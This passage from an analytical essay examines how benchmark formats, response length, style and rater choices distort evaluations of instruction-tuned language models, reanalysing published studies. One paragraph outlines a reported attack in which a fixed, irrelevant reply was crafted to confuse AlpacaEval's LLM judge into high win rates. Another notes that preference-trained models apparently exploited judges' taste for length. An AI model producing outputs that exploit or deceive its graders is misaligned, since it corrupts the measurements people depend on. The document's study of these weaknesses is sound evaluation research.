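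The conclusion is less secure for GSM8K, which has no equivalent of the cloze test. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format. If the newer models had learned real skill from similar data, fine-tuning could have taught the older models the same skill. Scores could then be equal after the adjustment even though the newer models' original lead was real.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that their findings also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, including several versions of Vicuna. Training on FLAN V2 is clearly training on MMLU's task, because the dataset contains many multiple-choice questions. The same adjustment, training every model on the same multiple-choice questions before testing, would suit the twelve Tülu models. If this erased FLAN V2's lead on MMLU, the lead would be weak evidence that FLAN V2 is good for teaching facts.

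### Whether instruction tuning adds knowledge

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion about knowledge without using benchmarks. They had experts and GPT-4 rate responses to 800 open-ended prompts. They also checked how likely the base model would have been to choose each word or word fragment in a tuned model's response, given the same preceding text.

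When researchers trained only small adapters, as in the QLoRA study, the tuned model mostly produced the same words as the base model would have. The main changes came in the first 5% of each sentence. Training on 1,000 examples gave about the same quality as training on as many as 326,000. Updating all the weights led to larger changes throughout each sentence and more factual errors. Many of the wrong words appeared in training examples on similar subjects.

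This may help explain why the Tülu study's fully trained Open Assistant model scored so far below the QLoRA study's adapter-trained one on MMLU with five worked examples. But lost knowledge isn't a complete explanation, because the Tülu model did much better without the examples.

Ghosh and colleagues studied ordinary instruction datasets and single-turn exchanges, and warn against applying their results to fine-tuning in general. Later training on long mathematical reasoning brought large gains in skill. For the datasets of 2022 and 2023, though, a higher MMLU score after tuning probably reflects better use of knowledge already in the base model.

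### Base models ahead of tuned ones

If tuning mostly changes how a model presents what it knows, a base model should do about as well once the test makes allowance for its habits. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report that base models can even do better. They tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. These are some of their GSM8K scores:

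| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base model outscored the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, five times by more than 26 points. With eight examples, each type of model scored higher in four pairs. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns more than on "intrinsic reasoning".

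The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it tested the base and tuned models differently. The researchers had each base model respond 20 times, starting each response with a different one of its 20 most likely first tokens. They also sampled the tuned models 20 times, but at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the responses nearly identical. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired some of the faulty JSON. The base models had no such requirement, and a second language model extracted the answers from their responses.

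Without examples, the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 all scored between 67 and 70, despite their very different sizes. With examples, all four scored above 95. A problem with the prompt or the grading explains these scores better than a shared weakness in grade-school arithmetic. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left the use of identical sampling methods to future work.

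They also tested medical calculations, and most of the base models again scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions. However, in the test without examples, the base versions of two unrelated models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

The effect of grading is clearer in their results on Math-500, a set of harder problems, where they scored the same responses with two programs. One put the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead of the tuned version, and the other put it 0.8 ahead. For Kimi K2, the two programs disagreed about which version was better. When the researchers inspected individual cases, they found that both programs had rejected the answer "C" because the reference had it in brackets, and one had rejected a correct fraction because of how the model typeset it. On a set of altered problems,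 the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.8 with one program and 68.1 with the other.

Tuned models don't generally score lower than their base versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, found that tuned models scored at least as well as their base models in every family it examined. On some tasks, tuning raised the score from zero. The zero could mean that the base model lacked the knowledge being tested, or that it never gave an answer in a usable form.

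Research on models during pretraining supports the idea that a demanding test format can hide an ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested saved copies of one 7B model from different stages of pretraining. In the analogy tests, the model either produced the answer or chose between given answers. It showed the ability earlier in training when it only had to choose, which is the easier format. Using only the harder format would have made the model appear to learn analogies later than it did.

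### Format as a skill

Some of what benchmark scores measured besides knowledge was also useful. People use language models inside other software, which may need a single label, a number or valid JSON, and can't use a correct answer in the wrong form. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that developers rarely use base models without adapting them first, so a model's performance after preparation may matter more than its performance before.

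They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared than the rest. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. On this view, training a model on multiple-choice questions is proper preparation, and the fair response is to allow the same training for every model.

This argument defends the practice well, but it is weaker support for treating the scores as evidence that a model follows formats in general. At 7B, the Super-NaturalInstructions model gave short answers well but failed when the examples called for reasoning, while the ShareGPT model did badly when the examples called for short answers. Each had learned the form of its own training data and would have looked reliable on a benchmark that used that form. A developer who needs a model to follow whatever format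 a user requests would learn more from testing several formats on the same questions.

Penalizing a correct answer for coming in a full sentence makes sense when a program will copy the answer into a database, but less sense when researchers use the score to compare how much chatbots know. If researchers published both the share of responses that a program could grade and the share of those that were correct, readers could apply the penalty only where it suits their purpose.

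## How length and style affect preference ratings

Exact match and F1 penalize a correct answer for being long, while preference ratings seem to reward length. In the Tülu study, the win rates of 13B models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their responses. If GPT-4 preferred longer answers, length would explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks and preference ratings. Later experiments show that length affects the choices of both LLM judges and people, but the measured effects are too small to easily account for a win rate as low as the FLAN V2 model's 3.2%.

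### A judge that counts tokens

Wang and colleagues followed up their correlation with a dummy judge, a program that picked whichever of two responses had more distinct tokens. They used it in place of GPT-4 to compute each model's win rate against text-davinci-003. In a linear fit, the dummy judge's win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's ($R^2 = 0.91$).

GPT-4 didn't judge by unique tokens alone, since the dummy judge generally gave higher win rates. If the dummy judge gave a model 60% and GPT-4 gave it 50%, then on at least a tenth of the prompts the model used more unique tokens and GPT-4 still preferred text-davinci-003. With those win rates, the judges could agree on anywhere from 10% to 90% of the prompts, because a win rate doesn't show which comparisons a model won. Wang and colleagues compared the judges only on win rates, and concluded that unique tokens are a key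 part of what GPT-4 prefers but not all of it.

A high correlation can also come from a small effect. Suppose twelve models write equally good answers, and the longer of two answers wins 60% of the time. A model that always wrote the longer answer would win 60% of its comparisons, and one that always wrote the shorter answer would win 40%. If the other ten were spread evenly in between, and each model answered 805 prompts, length and win rate would have a correlation of about 0.96, even though length would have changed the result of at most one comparison in ten.

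Longer answers may also be better ones. A plan for a road trip needs a route, stops and driving times, and each of these adds words. In the Tülu study, the datasets with the longest responses came from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Open Assistant's volunteers, so length was linked to capable authors. Models with high win rates also tended to do well on HumanEval and TruthfulQA, neither of which rewards length itself.

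Across the twelve datasets, the average length of the training responses has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the trained model's win rate. But the model trained on Baize won more than three times as often as the one trained on CoT, though the responses in the two datasets are about equally long. Dolly's responses are longer than Alpaca's, yet the model trained on Dolly won less often.

### One model at three lengths

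A better test is to change the length of the answers while keeping the model the same. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by adding an instruction to each prompt. One version asked the model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and another asked for as much detail as possible. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline model. Each cell in the table gives the win rate in percent before and after the paper's correction for length.

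| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

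GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, before correcting for length, was 23% with an added sentence asking it to be brief and 64% with one asking for detail. Its knowledge was the same in both cases. Mixtral, a much weaker open model, scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be brief. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

Longer answers did little to raise the win rates of weak models. Alpaca 7B won less than 3% of its comparisons even when told to be verbose, though it may not have followed the instruction well. Guanaco-13B's answers on the leaderboard were longer on average than those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (1,774 against 1,140), but it won only 3.5% of its comparisons, while GPT-4 won 15.8%.

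These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the widest gap in the Tülu study length could explain. Win rates are easier to compare as log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, because a move from 3% to 6% is a bigger change than one from 50% to 53%. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be verbose instead of concise shifted its log-odds by 1.8, the largest shift in the table. The gap between the FLAN V2 model's 3.2% and the ShareGPT model's 70.5% is 4.3, more than twice as large. The Tülu study used a different judge and rival, and a model trained on FLAN V2 probably writes far less than GPT-4 Turbo does when asked to be concise. Length could therefore explain more of the gap than this comparison suggests, but to explain all of it, the effect would have to be much stronger than Dubois and colleagues observed.

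### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's makers originally didn't correct for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that human raters probably wouldn't have rewarded. Dubois and colleagues therefore set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its rival's.

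Their method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less.

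The researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the middle term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all 805 prompts. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the two models still turns a 30% win rate into 70%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing a win rate by length, generally lose these properties.

For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave answers a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. To match its published win rates, this illustration sets $\theta_m - \theta_b$ to −0.84 and $\phi_{m,b}$ to 1.1. If all prompts are equally hard, the last term disappears. If every answer is also one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the length term is $1.1 \times \tanh(-1)$, or about −0.84. The log-odds then add up to −1.68, which is a win rate of about 16%. With the length term at zero, the log-odds are −0.84 and the win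 rate is about 30%. The published figures are 15.8% and 30.2%. If the answers had been two standard deviations shorter, the length term would have grown only to −1.06.

The correction moved GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard. It lowered the win rate of Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model whose answers were longer than the baseline's, from 33.2% to 29.7%. That model had won twice as often as GPT-4 before the correction but ended up slightly behind it. In general, proprietary models rose, while the largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues suggest that those open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

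Controlling for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. If length had influenced AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and the Arena's voters equally, removing its effect from the judge's verdicts alone should have lowered the correlation. The increase therefore suggests that length influences the judge more than the voters. The evidence is modest, though, because the increase has a p-value of 0.07.

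### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The Arena's own votes also depend on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses a similar regression on votes by people, with terms for formatting as well as length. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

$$\sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Without the sum, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the same predictions as the Elo formula on a different scale. One unit of $\beta$ equals about 174 Elo points. Each $z_k$ compares the two answers on one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. LMSYS divides the difference between the two counts by their total, then normalizes the result. A 20-token difference is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1020) but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60).

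In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally good one, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so part of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for length, or for something that comes with it.

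The table shows how the controls changed the overall ranks of five models. Models that the votes can't separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had shared a rank with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both fell well below it. The changes were similar on the Arena's harder prompts, where Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th. Formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did, although length had the larger coefficient across all votes. How far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is.

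The top-ranked model stayed first under every control, so style didn't determine the whole ranking. Style had the most influence where many models had similar ratings, much as answer order had the most influence on GPT-4's verdicts when models were close.

Chen, Chiang and Li later added emoji count and positivity of tone to the Arena's controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also uses a style control in ranking models by user preference.

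### Real quality that comes with length

All of these controls can remove quality along with bias. The regression shows that longer answers win more often, but not whether voters liked the length itself or something that made the answers longer. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a chain of thought, which can make an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and more accurate. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on some problems and is right more often when it does, and voters care only about correct answers. The regression would still attribute some of those wins to length, and the model's controlled score would fall. Chen and colleagues make the same point about tone, since positive answers may also be better.

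The correction can also be too generous to short answers. If someone asks for an essay and a model writes one sentence, the main fault is that the essay is missing, but a length-controlled win rate partly compensates for the answer's shortness. For a question like "Who painted The Night Watch?", a short answer may be all the user wanted, so using one length coefficient for all prompts can't be right in both cases.

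Dubois and colleagues showed how much the length correction could inflate a win rate by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the correction treated the losses as an effect of short responses and raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

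This objection matters a great deal for models trained on templated data. Their answers are short partly because they learned to stop early, which often means leaving out what the user asked for. A length-controlled score would estimate how they might do with longer answers, which they don't write. The raw win rate is the better guide to which model people would choose to use, while the length-controlled one is more useful for judging whether a model's answers are good for their length.

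LMSYS wrote that it hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the effect of length from the effects of features that accompany it. Researchers can also change one feature at a time in finished answers and see how the scores change.

### Altered answers and an LLM judge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues took this second approach in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), using Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They started with the answers of a Llama 3 8B model that had scored well. For one version, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand, for instance turning "always" into "never". For the others, they told GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, to rewrite the answers in a different style without changing or removing any factual claims.

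| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

These losses would lower a model's score from 40 to about 35 with the factual errors and 15 with the compressed text. Of these tests, the compression test comes closest to changing length without changing content, and the judge penalized brevity almost five times as much as a serious error.

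The comparison is somewhat uneven because an error in one sentence leaves the rest of a long answer intact, whereas sarcasm and compression affect every line. Extreme compression can also make text hard to follow, even if it preserves every fact. GPT-4o mini may have missed many of the errors, so the small penalty could reflect this more than a low weight on accuracy. Either way, brevity can apparently lower a model's rating more than factual errors do. Researchers would have to show people the same altered answers to learn whether their ratings would differ from GPT-4o mini's.

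In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a language model to write deliberately flawed answers, then compared how crowd workers, experts and LLMs judged them. They found a worrying bias in the evaluation of answers with factual errors.

Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate each model's answers on five qualities as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and only 0.114 for conciseness. The style correlation is weaker evidence than the results from their edited answers, because the same judge gave all the ratings at once, and its overall impression may have shaped the style rating instead of the reverse. The models also ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and over such a range most good qualities increase together.

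The researchers then checked the judge's scores against 19 existing benchmarks, which they grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B trained on three instruction datasets, before and after preference training with DPO. Magpie and UltraChat both consist of text generated by language models.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
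|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu mixture and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, the Tülu mixture produced the best results on all three groups of benchmarks but the lowest score from the judge. Magpie was last on instruction following and safety, but the judge scored it four times as high as the Tülu mixture. DPO then more than doubled Magpie's judge score and lowered its world knowledge score by 1.8 points. It also raised Magpie's safety score by 5 points, so the judge's score and the benchmark scores didn't always move in opposite directions.

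This resembles the disagreement of 2023, with newer models and a different judge. Feuer and colleagues conclude that LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can score much higher with a judge without knowing more. It doesn't show that style caused those gains, because the datasets differ in many ways. The researchers caution against assuming that every test with an LLM judge has the same biases.

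Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, got an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The reply worked only because they had designed it to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, so the result reveals a security weakness and doesn't prove that judges care only about appearances. Constant replies that only tried to sound persuasive, with claims about their own accuracy and completeness, won less than 1% of the time, which is evidence that a confident style can't replace an answer to the question. The experiment also illustrates the risk in correcting for length. The successful reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

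### Length in human choices

People choose the longer response more often than chance, but far from always. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how well length alone predicts human preference in 5,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. It uses the AUC, which here is the probability that the preferred response is the longer one, so a value of 0.5 would mean that length does not predict preference.

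| Dataset | What people compared | AUC of length | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answers from a model | 0.594 | 7% |
| HH-RLHF | Replies from an AI assistant | 0.609 | 16% |
| SHP | Replies written by people on Reddit | 0.673 | 8% |

Length was the strongest predictor of preference in SHP, where people wrote all the responses, so the preference for longer answers isn't just a reaction to the way chatbots write. As with the other correlations, it may reflect the effort and information in the longer replies.

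The last column gives the share of comparisons in which both responses fell within the same 10-word length band. Yuan and colleagues used only these pairs to rule out length as an explanation for other results, which meant setting aside 84% to 93% of their data. In ordinary preference data, the two responses are rarely about the same length.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much length might affect a win rate. If length had no other connection with quality, a model whose responses were always longer would win about 61% of its comparisons in HH-RLHF, and one whose responses were always shorter would win about 39%. With SHP's figure, the range would be 33% to 67%. Large differences in length could have a stronger effect than these averages, especially when one response is a single word. Still, when GPT-4 was the judge, the FLAN V2 model lost 97% of its comparisons, which is far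 outside either range.

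## How raters, prompts and rating scales affect preference ratings

A preference rating depends on the responses and on the evaluator's choice of judges, prompts and rating question. Two of the Tülu models ranked in the opposite order when these choices changed. Tülu-7B had a higher GPT-4 win rate than the 65B human-mixture model (48.6% versus 43.4%), but human raters found fewer of its responses acceptable (68.7% versus 72.3%).

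### The acceptability reversal

Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that comparisons by a language model can hide a model's deficiencies. In their reading, the 65B model was more likely to give an acceptable answer, though not necessarily a very good one. But the two results came from different tests. GPT-4 compared answers to 805 prompts, while people judged answers to 332 prompts without comparing them.

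Raters never compared Tülu-7B directly with the human-mixture model, but they compared both with Tülu-65B on the same 332 prompts. If a tie counts as half a win, Tülu-7B scored 38.8% and the human-mixture model scored 35.0%. So when people compared responses, they put Tülu-7B slightly ahead, as GPT-4 had. The order reversed only when the same people judged acceptability, which suggests that the ranking depended more on the question asked than on whether people or GPT-4 answered it.

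All of these gaps are small, however. The difference in acceptability is 12 responses out of 332, or about one standard error, and GPT-4's gap of 5.2 points is about two standard errors. Stanford AIMS's *Tulu Human Evaluation* provides the acceptability judgements for each prompt, so a more sensitive test on matched responses is possible.

Even if this particular reversal is partly noise, raters can favour different responses depending on whether they judge acceptability or choose the more helpful response. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One model writes, "Blot it, then dab it with cold water and a little wool detergent." Another gives six steps, explains why rubbing spreads the stain and covers dried stains, but its last step recommends chlorine bleach, which damages wool. A rater judging whether each response is acceptable should pass the first and fail the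 second, but a rater choosing the more helpful one may pick the second for its five good steps, especially if the rater overlooks the bleach.

Raters can favor the model with fewer acceptable answers even if they notice every error. For example, a terse model might give acceptable answers to eight of ten prompts, and a model that writes fuller answers might do so for seven. Both are acceptable on six prompts, only the terse model on two, only the fuller model on one, and neither on the last. If a rater always chooses an acceptable answer over an unacceptable one, and otherwise chooses the fuller answer, the fuller model wins eight of the ten comparisons.

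Preference ratings also depend on which model is used for comparison. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing every model with text-davinci-003 may give models too much credit for avoiding its weaknesses and too little for sharing its strengths. Acceptability judgements avoid this problem because they don't involve a comparison model.

### Comparing responses or scoring them one at a time

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared head-to-head judgments with separate scores, using language models as judges. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored each separately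 from 1 to 7. The four judges ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not reliably switch less often.

A second test used pairs of answers that should have tied. Each prompt combined a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program confirmed that both answers followed all three. The judges were told to consider only the rules. They declared a tie in just 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time.

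This is good evidence that comparisons magnify small differences in style. It is weaker evidence that separate scores are better overall, because a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can make subtle differences hard to see. The MT-Bench rewrites may also have improved some answers, and no program checked the answers in that test.

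Researchers also defend comparisons by arguing that raters agree more often when making them. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) bases this argument on earlier research and does not test it again. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compromised by showing raters two responses together but having them score each one, because an earlier study had found that this produced the best agreement. Agreement is a limited defence, though, because raters who all prefer the more confident answer agree perfectly even when it is wrong.

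Researchers can also ask raters about several qualities instead of one. For *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) had two groups of crowd workers and two language models rate single responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. To show why several ratings are needed, they compare two answers about smelly gym shoes. One suggests washing the shoes or using a deodorizer, and the other is a seven-point list that includes baking soda and a night in the freezer. A rater could reasonably prefer the first for its brevity or the second for its detail. GPT-4 did best overall of the four models they tested, but it had the top score in only 10 of the 20 combinations of evaluator and quality.

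People can also rank models in the opposite order when they rate a different quality. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) trained three base models on a cleaned version of Alpaca and gave them tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Three people rated each response from 1 to 3 on whether it sounded natural, whether it was relevant and in the required format, and whether it was correct. The table shows the English results, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

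| Base model | Natural | Relevant and in format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 99 | 73 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 99 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-SW3 6.7B | 99 | 79 | 35 |

GPT-SW3, a model for Nordic languages and English, ranked first of three models on relevance and last on correctness. The three were level on naturalness. A rater who is asked a single overall question has to decide how much each of these qualities counts, so two raters who see the same strengths and faults can still disagree.

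People may value things that no list of qualities includes, though. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 317 million judgements that people had made in ordinary life, such as votes on forum answers and editors' choices of stories. They trained models to predict these judgements from features that a program can check, from those features plus written criteria, or from the full text. In every field, including mathematics and software, models that used the full text predicted preferences better than models that used the features and criteria. When the researchers made a preference model rely more on the written criteria, it lost some of what the criteria had left out. The texts were not chatbot responses, but the finding is a reason to keep asking people which response they prefer, even if style affects their answers.

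### What the agreement figures measure

Agreement figures can't be used to rank these methods, because they measure different things and only one of them corrects for chance agreement. The Tülu raters agreed with each other at a rate of 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on comparisons. OpenAI reported 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers. The QLoRA study's figure, which does correct for chance, was a kappa of only 0.25 between GPT-4 and the majority vote of its human raters.

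Kappa makes that allowance with the formula

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. About 80% of the responses in the Tülu agreement check were probably acceptable, judging by the models' overall rates. Two raters who each accepted 80% of responses at random would agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of the time. For the comparisons, where the Tülu measure gives partial credit for ties, random verdicts in the study's overall proportions would score about 0.57. The next table applies the formula to these rough estimates.

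| Reported figure | What had to match | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (Tülu) | Two people, on whether one response is acceptable | about 0.68 | about 0.50 |
| 0.72 (Tülu) | Two people, on the better response or a tie | about 0.57 | about 0.35 |
| 72.6% (InstructGPT) | Two labelers, on the better response | about 50%, if ties are rare | about 0.45 |
| 0.25 (QLoRA) | GPT-4 and the majority of human raters | already removed | 0.25 |

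The correction narrows the range, but the figures still can't be compared directly. Raters disagree more when answers are close in quality, and the studies compared different models on different prompts. The QLoRA figure also involves GPT-4's judgments, so a low value could mean that GPT-4 judged badly, that the people did, or that the answers were hard to tell apart.

Agreement on whole systems is a different matter again. For the eight systems in the QLoRA tournament, the researchers reported a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between the human and GPT-4 rankings. These are the Elo ratings, with a column for a second set of prompts that only GPT-4 judged:

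| System | Vicuna prompts, people | Vicuna prompts, GPT-4 | Open Assistant prompts, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 909 | 902 | – |

The published ratings give a correlation of 0.62 between the human and GPT-4 rankings, not 0.55. Guanaco-7B accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, since people ranked it third and GPT-4 ranked it last. Without it, the correlation across the other seven systems is 0.96, because the only remaining difference is that ChatGPT and Guanaco-13B swap places.

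Raters usually agree more about how systems rank than about single responses, because averaging reduces random error. In *HELM Instruct*, GPT-4's ratings of individual responses correlated with those of the two groups of crowd workers at 0.66 and 0.56. Averaging the ratings over each set of prompts raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.90. But averaging does not remove errors that most raters share. If raters generally trust a confident tone, for example, adding more raters will not remove that bias.

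### Whether raters notice factual errors

Hosking and colleagues tested this by telling several models to answer in a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative one, or by giving them no instruction about tone. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked which responses contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves. The percentages exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

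| Tone of the responses | Crowd workers found a factual error | The researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate when the prompt gave no instruction about tone, and at less than a tenth when it asked for an assertive tone. The two groups also ranked the tones in opposite orders by error rate. A developer relying on the crowd workers would have concluded that assertive responses were the most accurate, although the researchers found the most errors in them.

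The second finding is less certain than the first. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they were looking for, and admit that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer facts to get wrong. These problems don't come close to explaining why the crowd workers found so few errors in the assertive responses.

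Access to a search engine evidently wasn't enough for the crowd workers to catch errors, although they had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for seven kinds of error, and their typical pay of more than £13 an hour suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair, which is little time to verify two product descriptions. The crowd workers who rated imitation models highly may have missed errors in the same way. The Tülu raters, who could also search, were researchers and students. No study described here had both crowd workers and raters like these judge the same responses from models trained on templated and chat data, so we don't know how much the Tülu raters' expertise helped.

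Raters' judgement of one quality also affects their judgement of others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less accurate, yet workers marked it as containing more factual errors. Errors also affected the overall score more when workers checked for them before scoring than when other workers gave only a score. The order of questions on a form can therefore change how much accuracy affects the overall score.

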